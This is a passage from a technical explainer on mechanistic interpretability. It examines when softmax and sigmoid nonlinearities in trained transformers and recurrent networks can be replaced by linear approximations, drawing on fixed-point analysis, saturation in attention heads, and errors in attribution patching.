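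These networks were trained with their new functions from the start, so they show only that the task doesn't need the exponential's curvature. The small scores and the cancellation between heads make it likely that the trained softmax network doesn't need it either. Replacing the exponential with 1 + x in that network would test this directly.

### Contexts longer than in training

Softmax and linear attention perform differently when the number of examples in the context changes between training and testing. He and colleagues trained networks with 40 examples in the context and tested them with 10 to 100. Beyond 40 examples, the softmax networks kept improving, whether they had one head or several, while the linear attention network's error began to rise.

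The linear layer fails because it adds up contributions from all the examples and multiplies the sum by a fixed number. After training on contexts of 40 examples, its weights include a factor of 1/40. If it predicts 88% of the correct answer on average with 40 examples, it will predict 176% with 80 and 220% with 100, where its error is larger than if it always predicted zero. A softmax divides by a sum that grows with the context, so the size of its prediction stays about right.

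The division matters here, not the exponential. The networks with other functions, including 1 + Cx, also handled longer contexts because they too divided by the sum. Dividing the linear layer's output by the actual number of examples would remove the main cause of its failure.

The same problem can arise when a researcher fits a line to a trained softmax. Near equal scores, the softmax has a slope of 1/n for a context of n tokens, so a line fitted on contexts of 40 tokens is twice as steep as it should be on contexts of 80. The slope and intercept have to change with n, because a substitution test that uses one fixed slope would fail on longer inputs even if the softmax were almost perfectly linear at every length.

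Adding examples doesn't remove all of the softmax networks' error. In a very long context with Gaussian inputs, each network's prediction approaches a fixed fraction of the correct answer, 2μω = 0.89 for the two-head network and μω = 0.74 for the one-head network. This leaves squared errors of about 0.013 and 0.07, compared with a variance of 1 for the correct answers. The multipliers are right for about 40 examples but slightly too small for thousands.

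### Repeating the gradient step

Recent theory has extended the gradient-descent account. Boursier and Boyer's results on long prompts carry theorems about linear attention over to softmax, and Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, study what happens when a network applies the same attention layer repeatedly. Their network estimates the regression coefficients themselves. It writes each estimate into the context as a new token, and the layer then updates it:

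new estimate = old estimate − A × (gradient of the squared error)

The network learns the matrix A in training. Each repetition reduces the error if A suits the new task, but repetition can make the error grow if it doesn't, which Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking.

The outcome depends on how many different regression tasks the network was trained on and how many examples are in its context. Their formula gives a minimum of 3.5 training tasks per unknown coefficient to avoid overthinking when the training data is noiseless and there are two examples per coefficient. The minimum falls to about 1.6 with four examples per coefficient. When there are fewer examples than coefficients, the error can't reach zero no matter how many times the layer repeats its step.

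This work assumes most of the gradient-descent account instead of testing it. To make the mathematics tractable, Takanami and Pehlevan fixed every part of the attention layer except A, so the layer could only perform a gradient update. They justify this with earlier analyses of training and with experiments in which unrestricted linear layers learned nearly the same structure. They also report that softmax networks show the same qualitative pattern of improvement, saturation and overthinking. This supports the theory's predictions about error, but a softmax network could follow the same pattern without its attention weights being linear in the scores.

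## Recurrent networks: a separate line at each operating point

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step and feeds the result into the next one. A line that replaces a sigmoid in that update has to stay accurate over many steps, even as its earlier errors shift its inputs. It also has to fit a gate whose value may be near 0 at one word and near 1 at the next.

Even a perfect line for every gate would not make the network linear. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, shows why. As *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) sets out, a GRU keeps a single state and updates it with a gate f:

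new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × candidate

The candidate is a proposed new value that the network computes from the input and the old state. If f is a linear function of the old state, the product f × old state is quadratic in the old state, and the degree at least doubles with every further step. After 20 steps, the polynomial would have a degree of over a million.

### How a small error grows

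A single unit is enough to show the effect of feedback. Suppose the unit's value h changes at each step according to

h → 4(σ(h) − 0.5)

The factor of 4 makes the slope at zero exactly 1, so small values fade very slowly. The table compares the unit, started at h = 1, with three straight lines. The figures are new calculations.

| Update | Slope | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
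| Sigmoid | varies | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Best line for inputs from −1 to 1 | 0.953 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Best line for inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 0.794 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Tangent line at zero | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The line for inputs from −1 to 1 explains 99.96% of the variance of a single step, but after 20 steps its value is 20% too low. The next line, from the earlier worked example, has an R² of 0.993 but loses almost all of the value the unit should have kept. With the tangent line, the value does not decay at all and ends up more than twice as large as it should be.

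Slope errors matter most where the network retains information. If the true slope were 0.5, about a millionth of the starting value would remain after 20 steps, so it would not matter that a line with a slope of 0.475 left even less.

### States where the network stays put

A researcher can look for fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged, and fit a separate line around each instead of fitting one line to everything.

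Changing the factor in the example from 4 to 6 gives the unit three fixed points, at 0, 2.58 and −2.58. The slope at 0 is 1.5, so small deviations from 0 grow by half at each step. At the other two points the slope is 0.39, so deviations shrink quickly. The unit is now a one-bit memory, and if noise pushes it from 2.58 down to 2.0, it moves back through 2.28, 2.45 and 2.52 over the next three steps. No single line can reproduce this behavior, because a line with fixed points at both 2.58 and −2.58 has to be h → h, which also keeps 2.0 in place.

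For a network with many units, a Jacobian J from the current state to the next takes the place of the slope. If d is a small deviation from a fixed point, the deviation one step later is approximately Jd. Along an eigenvector of J, each step simply multiplies the deviation by a number λ, the eigenvalue, so after k steps it has changed by a factor of λᵏ. The deviation fades if λ is smaller than 1 in size and grows if it is larger. If λ is close to 1, the network can store information in that direction. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate. The time constant

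τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

is the number of steps in which a fading deviation shrinks to 37% of its size. It is about 1,000 steps for λ = 0.999.

Sussillo and Barak turned this idea into a procedure for trained networks in *Opening the Black Box* (2012). Their networks have no gates and use tanh, a sigmoid rescaled to range from −1 to 1. The networks run in continuous time, so the state x moves with velocity F(x), and a direction is stable if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative.

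The researcher first runs the trained network on its task and collects states that it visits. From each of these, an optimiser searches for a state with the smallest possible value of

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

while the input stays constant. This quantity is zero only at a fixed point. Simply letting the network run would find only the stable fixed points, whereas the search also finds saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few. The researcher then computes the Jacobian and its eigenvectors at each point, and works out how the state moves between the regions around them.

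The search can also stop at slow points, where the state drifts too slowly to matter during the task. Sussillo and Barak accept a local linear approximation where the linear term of the Taylor expansion is larger than both this drift and the quadratic term.

Sussillo and Barak tried the procedure on a 1,000-unit network that stores whether the last pulse on each of three inputs was +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of stored values, and saddles with a single unstable direction lay between them. To test what the saddles do, they gradually increased the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network's state passed closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough that the state moved to a different stable point.

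A linear approximation can be useful even far from the fixed point around which it is taken. In a 200-unit network that produces sine waves at 51 frequencies, the network's state circled a fixed point at some distance during each wave. The eigenvalues of the linear approximations at those points predicted the frequencies closely, and the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along every wave.

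Sussillo and Barak also ran a substitution test on a 100-unit network that outputs the average of the last two pulses. The network stores the two values as a position on a plane of slow points. They replaced it with a series of linear systems, using at each moment the Jacobian of the nearest of 2,000 slow points. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store it and move the previous one into the older slot. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one, or typical errors of 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses between about −1 and 1. The linear systems therefore approximated storing the new value much better than moving the old one.

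Researchers have since applied the procedure to language tasks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) started the search from more than 25,000 states of recurrent networks that sort short requests into seven categories, and found both stable points and saddles. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) found saddles in every network it examined on the same data.

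### A line of near-fixed points in sentiment networks

The best-known application to gated networks is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For comparison, they trained a bag-of-words model, which adds up a learned weight for each word.

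| Test accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.4% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Network without gates | 93.0% | 87.1% | 78.1% |
| Update-gate network (one gate) | 95.7% | 88.0% | 77.7% |
| GRU | 95.8% | 86.9% | 80.3% |
| LSTM | 95.1% | 86.9% | 80.1% |

On IMDB the bag of words beat all four networks, so only the Yelp results give clear evidence that gates helped.

For each kind of network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 near-fixed points with the input set to zero. At these points, a typical component of the state changes by less than 0.0001 per word. The points lie along a nearly straight curve, and the state's position along it determines the network's answer. Positive words push the state towards one end, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. This is called a line attractor, because the state returns to the line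 if pushed off it but stays at whatever position along the line it reaches.

The eigenvalues in the LSTM trained on Yelp fit this picture. The slowest direction has a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review has about 175 words. Over that length, the slowest direction keeps about 84% of a word's effect and the next two about 17%. To a good approximation, the effect of a word x on the final state is

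r (l · J_in x)

Here J_in is the Jacobian for the input, and l and r are the left and right eigenvectors of the slowest direction. The vector r points along the line, and l · J_in x is how much the word x adds to the running total. Its sign matched the word's sentiment at all the fixed points, so the network is mainly counting positive and negative words.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared the LSTM's next state with the prediction of the linear system at the nearest fixed point. The error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. This is a lenient test, since each prediction started from the LSTM's true previous state. The measure also compares the error with the whole state rather than with the change the word caused. If most words move the state only slightly, predicting no change might do nearly as well, but the paper doesn't report that baseline.

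When they ran the linear system for many steps, it drifted away from the LSTM, and its classification accuracy was "much worse" (they give no figure). A linear model that they trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Since a linear update can evidently come close to the LSTM's accuracy, they attribute the linear system's poor accuracy to accumulated approximation errors.

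Such errors have large effects because the memory is long. With a true eigenvalue of 0.999, the first word keeps 84% of its effect after 175 words. If the local line gives 0.989, only 14% remains, and if it gives 1.009, the effect grows almost fivefold. Training a linear model directly on whole reviews avoids this problem because the loss penalises a wrong eigenvalue.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a system behaves like its linear approximation near a fixed point, but not if an eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue, and so does the one-unit example with the factor of 4. In that example, the tangent line predicts that a stored value will last forever, but the real value falls by half in 20 steps.

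### Negation and other context words

On Yelp reviews, the GRU is more than two percentage points more accurate than a bag-of-words model, which only counts words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, traced the difference to words such as "not" and "extremely", which change the effect of the words after them. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4% but made no real difference to the network without gates.

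When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave the GRU a word such as "not" followed by blanks, the state moved sideways off the line and returned over 5 to 10 steps. The input Jacobian is different while the state is off the line, so "awesome" after "not" has a different effect from "awesome" alone. They searched the 10,000 most common words for those that changed this Jacobian most. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where these words sent the state, and had average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Negations lay on one side of the plane spanned by these directions and intensifiers on the other.

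A compact formula describes the changed response:

J_in off the line = J_in on the line + Σₚ (displacement along direction p) × Aₚ

Each Aₚ is a fixed matrix. One term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. Each term multiplies a trace of an earlier word by the current word, much as linear attention weights multiply quantities from two tokens. The GRU's handling of context is therefore close to a polynomial of degree two, which no single linear system could reproduce.

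Interventions support this account. Removing the sideways displacement at every step disrupted the handling of context but not the counting. The network's learned starting state also lies off the line and makes the network give more weight to the first words of a review. Removing only this initial displacement lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, while removing a random two-dimensional part of the starting state did not lower it.

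Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model by adding weights that switch on after a context word and then fade. The fullest version, which also gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a review, raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB it beat the GRU, by 90.75% to 89.63%. But they trained this model on the reviews, not on the GRU's outputs, so these accuracies measure how well it classifies reviews, not how closely it reproduces the GRU.

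### Many local lines or one global line

A good local line is weak evidence that a network is linear, because any smooth function is close to its tangent over a small enough region. One line that works for every state supports a much stronger claim, because one formula covers the whole sequence. Local lines explain what information the network keeps, loses or repeats near a given state, but not how it moves from one region to another.

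A ReLU consists of exactly two straight lines, but it is nonlinear because its input determines which one applies. A recurrent network approximated by a separate line at each operating point is still nonlinear for a similar reason. Its state determines which line applies, and earlier inputs determine the state. In the one-bit memory, for example, the stored bit is which of the two stable points the unit is near.

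The number of lines can become enormous. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes networks of ReLU units, each with its own threshold. A network with N such units has 2ᴺ regions, each with its own linear system. If the state stays within a few dimensions, it can reach far fewer of them. With 100 units, a state confined to a plane can reach at most 5,051 regions instead of about 10³⁰. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) notes that a very large number of regions makes a network hard to interpret, but that surprisingly few nonlinear units can reproduce complex chaotic systems.

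*A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) tests how far the state can move before a line becomes inaccurate, using a network that reaches its answer through repeated updates. For one starting point and one disturbance, the state could move for about 25 steps before the old Jacobian caused significant errors.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), Smith, Linderman and Sussillo made the choice of line an explicit part of the model. They trained a recurrent network together with a small nonlinear network that computes, from the current state, the point at which to take the Jacobian. Extra terms in the loss pushed these points towards fixed points and kept the linear predictions close to the recurrent network's states.

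On the three-pulse memory task, with a GRU of 100 units, the switching system averaged 3.6% error over whole sequences. The standard method had an error of 29% on an ordinary GRU, even though it started from the true state at every step. But the joint training also gave the GRU a different set of fixed points, so the lower error shows only that a GRU can learn a solution that local lines describe well. An ordinary GRU may not learn one.

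The same method can also show when a single linear system works at every operating point. Smith and colleagues used it to model recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The switching system could have had a different Jacobian at every moment, but the Jacobian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so one linear system was enough for all 108 kinds of reach.

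### Networks that are linear once the input is known

Another way to avoid the problem is to let the input choose the line. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent network with no sigmoid or tanh at all. Each character x has its own matrix W_x and its own constant vector b_x, and the state changes by

new state = W_x × old state + b_x

After the characters x, y and z, the state is

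W_z W_y W_x h₀ + W_z W_y b_x + W_z b_y + b_z

where h₀ is the starting state. Each term after the first belongs to one character, and the logits for the next character are a sum of such contributions. For example, after "annual reve" the network has to choose between "revenue" and "reverse". The letters "reve" alone favour "reverse", and the exact contribution of "annual" tips the prediction to "revenue".

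The network is linear in its state but not in the text, because the matrices of y and z also transform the contribution of x. Most of its performance comes from using a different matrix for each character. On Wikipedia text with a 27-character alphabet, the network scored 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), while a version with one matrix for all characters scored 3.1. An LSTM and a GRU of the same size, about 1.3 million parameters, both scored 1.59.

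The switched network did worse than nonlinear networks in other settings. With only 80,000 parameters, it needed 1.92 bits, against 1.85 for the LSTM and 1.83 for the GRU. On a larger collection of news text, its best result was 1.36 bits, against 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. Giving each input its own matrix, as the network does for characters, is also impractical for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words.

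Newer designs replace the separate matrices with gates. *Parallel Scan Recurrent Neural Quantum States for Scalable Variational Monte Carlo* (2026) describes one such design, the minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gate depends on the current input but not on the old state. The update is therefore linear in the state even when the sigmoid saturates, so there is no need to approximate the sigmoid with a line. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient language models, covers a family of these gated linear networks and explains that removing the nonlinearity from the recurrence allows parallel training. When these layers are stacked, however, the input to a higher layer depends on earlier text through the nonlinear steps below it, so the exact sum of contributions holds within each layer but not for the whole network.

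*Liger* (2025) replaces the softmax attention in existing transformer language models with a gated recurrent memory. It then fine-tunes the converted models, so its results are not direct evidence that the original attention was linear.

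## Networks that depend on saturation

To select one item among many, copy it exactly or take a maximum, an attention head has to give one token nearly all the weight, whether that token's score is slightly or far above the others. A straight line cannot do this because its output changes by the same amount for every unit of input. It cannot rise steeply as the token's score passes the others and then level off.

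### Four tokens, one clear winner

Take four tokens with scores 0, 0, 0 and 8. The softmax gives the last token a weight of 0.999 and each of the others 0.0003. The expansion at equal scores gives 1.75 and −0.25. With values v₁ to v₄, the softmax returns almost exactly v₄, while the expansion returns

1.75v₄ − 0.25(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

If each token's value equals its score, the softmax returns 7.99 and the expansion returns 14, far above the largest value in the list.

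Suppose the line is refitted to inputs that each have three scores of 0 and one of 8, with the 8 in different positions. The centred scores then take only two values, −2 and 6, and a line with a slope of 0.125 matches every softmax weight. Its R² is 1, as for the gate with inputs at −4 and 4. The table shows this line's outputs for other scores.

| Scores | Softmax weights | Weights from the refitted line |
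|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 4, 8 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | −0.12, −0.12, 0.37, 0.87 |
| 0, 0, 0, 16 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 1.75 |

In the second row, a token with half the top score gets over a third of the weight, so the head no longer copies one value. In the third row, a larger gap between the top score and the rest makes no difference to the softmax output but nearly doubles the top token's weight under the linear replacement.

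### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The networks average 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs.

A number's score hardly depends on its position or on the number that supplies the query. The score rises by 1.236 on average when the number rises by 1, so the attention weight grows by a factor of e^1.236, or 3.44. A number that is 10 higher than another gets more than 200,000 times its weight. The head then copies the number it attends to, raising that number's logit by about 22 more than it raises the average other logit. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the scores that depends on position,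 average accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The hardest inputs may explain why the scores rise this steeply. They contain the largest number once and the next number down three times, such as 62, 62, 62 and 63. The three copies of 62 add to the same logit, so 63 gets the largest logit only if its weight is more than three times that of each copy. That requires a score step from 62 to 63 of more than ln 3, or 1.10, and the steps in the trained networks are slightly above this minimum.

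The best line through these attention weights explains only about half of their variance. The figures for the line are new calculations, which assume evenly spaced scores and perfect copying. For the input 10, 62, 62 and 63, the line gives weights of −0.49, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51. The two copies of 62 together get 0.98, so the network would answer 62. The softmax gives 63 a weight of 0.63 and the two copies of 62 a total of 0.37.

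Changing the slope would not help. A line with a positive slope gives the correct answer for this input only if its intercept is negative, but it then gives negative weights to four equal numbers, which rules out the correct answer for them. A line with a negative slope favours the 10.

Even so, the best line would choose the right answer for about 98% of inputs. The largest number always gets the largest single weight, and the network picks the highest logit, so the line fails only when a smaller number occurs more than once. A substitution test on random inputs would therefore make the line look much better than it is. The researcher should also test inputs in which the second-largest number repeats, because the softmax is essential there.

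The simplified description of these networks is good but incomplete. Gross and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy without running them on every input. A proof that analyses the attention scores, the copying and the skip connection separately guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. Shorter proofs that rely more on the simplified description guarantee only 61% to 70%. These bounds assume that everything the description leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, so they understate how accurate the description is in practice.

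### Competing plans in a Sokoban network

Selection can also take several steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is a stack of three LSTM layers whose memory has the same grid layout as the puzzle. It stores its plan in "path channels". A high value in the "right" channel at a square means that a box there will move right.

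Taufeeque and colleagues checked that these channels hold the plan by erasing the stored values of all 59 path channels at each step. This lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

When a box could go either down or right, both channels are active at first. The weights between channels then subtract each direction's activity from the others at the same square. Together with the sigmoid, this inhibition approximates an argmax, so only the strongest direction stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level they built with two equally good paths. In the intact network, the slightly stronger plan suppressed the other within two steps. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both plans stayed active.

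The experiment shows that the choice requires inhibition, but it leaves the sigmoid in place. A small model shows why a line could not replace it. Let a and b be the activity of two plans, and update them together by

a → σ(6(a − b))

b → σ(6(b − a))

Starting from 0.51 and 0.49, the two plans reach 0.995 and 0.005 after five steps and stay close to those values. The tangent line at zero triples the difference at every step, so it gives 2.93 and −1.93 after five steps and keeps growing. A line with less than a third of that slope shrinks the difference at every step, so both plans settle at 0.5. No line can amplify a small difference and then stop once one plan dominates.

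Taufeeque and colleagues found the same inhibition in four other networks trained from different seeds. But the causal test used one specially built level, so it does not show how often the network relies on this mechanism in ordinary play.

### When the answer depends on one token

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, worked out how much linear attention loses on a selection task. Each input is a sequence of L random Gaussian vectors, only one of which determines the correct answer. That vector's position varies between sequences, but a fixed direction that the network can learn helps identify it. The attention layer uses one learned direction for its scores and another for its values. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.

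In the first version of the task, the relevant token is shifted along the identifying direction by √ν standard deviations. The lowest error that linear attention can reach is

L(L − 1) / (L² + ν(L − 1))

With ten tokens and a shift of ten standard deviations (ν = 100), the relevant token is easy to identify, but the best linear approximation still has an error of 0.09. Its weights average 0.91 for the relevant token and 0.01 for each of the other nine. But the line passes on all the random variation in the scores, so each of those nine weights typically differs from 0.01 by about 0.09. Together, they cause four-fifths of the error. The softmax flattens this variation, and its error falls exponentially as ν grows.

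In the second version, the relevant token is the one furthest along the identifying direction, so the layer has to find a maximum. The lowest error linear attention can reach is then 1 − (1 + f²)/L, where f is the average maximum of L draws from a standard normal distribution. The table lists values of this formula.

| Tokens | Error of the best linear attention |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
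| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 tokens, linear attention does hardly better than always answering zero. The best softmax layer has no error at any length, but only in the limit where its scores grow without bound and the softmax becomes an argmax.

Duranthon and colleagues also separated the effect of the exponential from that of dividing by the sum. They tried softplus, which rises smoothly from zero and is almost a straight line for large scores, and divided its outputs by their sum. Its error was between those of linear attention and softmax. Varying the sequence length did not hurt it, but it fell further behind softmax as sequences got longer, because softplus rises too slowly for one token to outweigh many others.

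Dividing by the sum helps when the number of tokens varies, even if the scores carry no information about which token matters. When inputs are equally likely to have one, two or three tokens, the lowest error is 0.39 for softmax and 0.50 for linear attention.

These results compare the best possible layer of each kind, so they don't test what happens when a linear layer replaces softmax in a trained network. They assume unlimited data, but softmax also had the lower error in every setting that Duranthon and colleagues tried with limited training data and three tokens per sequence. Which kind is better depends on the task. In the regression networks described earlier, which had to average over many examples, linear attention did as well as softmax or better at the trained length.

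### How saturation misleads gradient estimates

Saturation also causes errors in a common method for finding which parts of a language model matter. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt but takes one component's activation from another prompt, then measures how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

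Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output, which amounts to replacing the rest of the network with its tangent.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching misses important queries and keys when the softmax is saturated. With the earlier scores of 0, 0, 0 and 8, if patching a key lowers the 8 to 0, the last token's weight falls by 0.749, from 0.999 to 0.25. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.008, because it multiplies the change in score by the gradient at the original score, which is 0.001.

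The repair recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In tests on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, many of the components the original method missed were queries and keys that changed the attention weights considerably. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these mistakes. This is good evidence that saturation caused them, since the repair changes only this step.

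According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about ln(1/α), which is about 8 for a weight of 0.0003. Replacing a whole activation with one from another prompt may not change the score that much, but a trained intervention can. In the paper's measurements, holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation, so changes in those weights explained little of that effect. The unintended part of a trained intervention's effect, however, came largely from changes in those weights.

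Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network after the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole path to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

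Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term for the whole path, once or in several small steps. The four-token example shows why the number of steps matters for a saturated softmax. The figures are new calculations for the attention weight alone.

| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.008 |
| Gradient and one second-order term | −0.040 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.79 |
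| Recomputed softmax | −0.749 (exact) |

A single second-order term still misses 95% of the change because the curve is almost flat at the starting point. Five second-order steps come within about 5% of the true change. The comparison with MLP neurons is therefore a weak objection to the repair by Kramár and colleagues, which computes the softmax exactly instead of relying on its curvature at one point. The repair doesn't correct errors that arise later in the network, but second-order steps can help reduce them. With five steps, Zhang and Wang reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

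### Linear attention in pretrained language models

If language models depended on saturation in many heads, replacing softmax with a line should harm them badly. Engineers have often put "linear attention" into pretrained models, but "linear" refers to how its compute grows with the length of the text. The weights come from φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function applied to the query q and the key k. If φ appends a 1 to each vector, the result is 1 + q·k, a straight line in the score. Other choices of φ can produce curves, including close approximations to the exponential.

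The exponential and the line 1 + x differ greatly when scores are high. At a score of 8, the exponential is 2,981 and the line is 9. The Taylor series of the exponential needs every term up to x¹⁵ to come within 1% of the true value.

The earlier experiments with random-feature attention and with RoBERTa are consistent with this. Models trained with softmax evidently need either attention weights close to those softmax produces or further training to adapt to the replacement.

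Performance is most likely to suffer on tasks that require looking something up. In associative recall, the model reads a sequence such as "A 2 B 8 C 4 A 3" and has to output the number that followed B. According to Duranthon and colleagues, some recurrent alternatives to softmax match or beat it on simple versions of this task, but fall behind when there are several questions about each sequence or when the text is real language.

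One recent result looks like direct evidence against linearity in a language model. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets. They measured the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one. A linear surrogate preserved 11.0% of this difference, while the best replacement preserved 91.9%.

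This result doesn't isolate the softmax, because the replacements act on the outputs of ten MLPs and fourteen attention heads at once. The low score could come from the MLPs, which in Pythia don't use a sigmoid gate, from the heads, or from an accumulation of errors. The best replacement runs each component as usual, including the softmax, and keeps only the part of its output that lies in certain directions, such as those that represent the open brackets. The gap between 0.110 and 0.919 is therefore between a linear stand-in and a method that keeps the nonlinearities.

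In the same paper, Ji and colleagues also measured a late-layer head that helps find the opening bracket the model has to close, without being saturated on that bracket. The head gives this bracket an average weight of only 0.18. When the researchers swapped in the key of a different type of bracket, the weight fell to 0.06, so the head responds to the bracket's type. But the matching bracket gets the highest weight in only 17.6% of cases, so an argmax would select another token in the rest.

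The effect of replacing the outputs of the eight first-layer heads can depend on the text. Ji and colleagues replaced these outputs with the average for each position, which removes all dependence on the particular input. The model kept 96% of the logit difference on artificial bracket strings and 87% on brackets in natural text, although the second figure comes from only 187 positions. A line would probably pass a substitution test in these heads too, but on the artificial strings it could add little, because the averages already preserve nearly all of the logit difference.

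### Recognising saturation in advance

The first thing to check is the gap between the top score and the next one. If the top token leads every other by at least g, the others together get a weight of at most (n − 1)e^(−g), where n is the number of tokens. Keeping their share below 1% requires a lead of 5.7 with four tokens and 11.5 with 1,000. A lead of 8 gives the top token nearly all the weight in the four-token example, but with 1,000 tokens it can leave up to a quarter of the weight on the others.

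A head can be saturated even if its attention doesn't depend on the content of the input. The copying heads in the regression transformers, for example, always pick the same relative position. The researcher should therefore also record how often the winning position changes with the content. In the max-of-four network it changes all the time, so no constant could replace the softmax.

The rule from *Whose Effect Is It?* helps with tokens that receive little weight. A token with a weight of 0.001 needs its score to rise by about 7 to receive half the weight. If the score varies by only 2 between inputs, the token's weight stays below 1%. If it varies by 10, the token may be irrelevant on one input and dominant on the next, and a line fitted mostly to inputs where the token is irrelevant will miss the change.

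For a large model, the repair to attribution patching can be used as a first screen that takes little compute. The researcher computes each query's and key's effect twice, once with the ordinary gradient and once with the softmax recomputed. The tangent line fails in heads where the two results differ widely. Saturation can cause this, but so can moderate curvature, so these heads still need a comparison between the best line, an argmax and a constant.

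An argmax is usually the better simplification when the winner changes between inputs, leads by a wide margin and is the only information that later layers use. The max-of-four network meets these conditions on most inputs. The largest number exceeds the next by about 13 on average, which gives a score gap of about 16 and leaves the runner-up almost no weight.

Near-ties are the exception. For 62, 62, 62 and 63, the softmax gives 53% of the weight to 63 and 47% to the three copies of 62 combined. With perfect copying, the correct logit would lead by about 1.5, compared with about 22 under an argmax. The argmax gives the right answer but doesn't show how close the network came to a mistake, so anyone using it to predict the network's errors would miss the inputs where they are most likely.

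The hard limit can also remove a delay that the network relies on. In the Sokoban network, each plan grows by only a few squares at a time, so a shorter path usually connects the box to its target before a longer one does. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the network's preference for short paths to this difference in timing. A sigmoid that takes several steps to saturate leaves time for the shorter path to connect first. An argmax at the first step would select a plan before either had reached the target, and the network could lose its preference for short paths.
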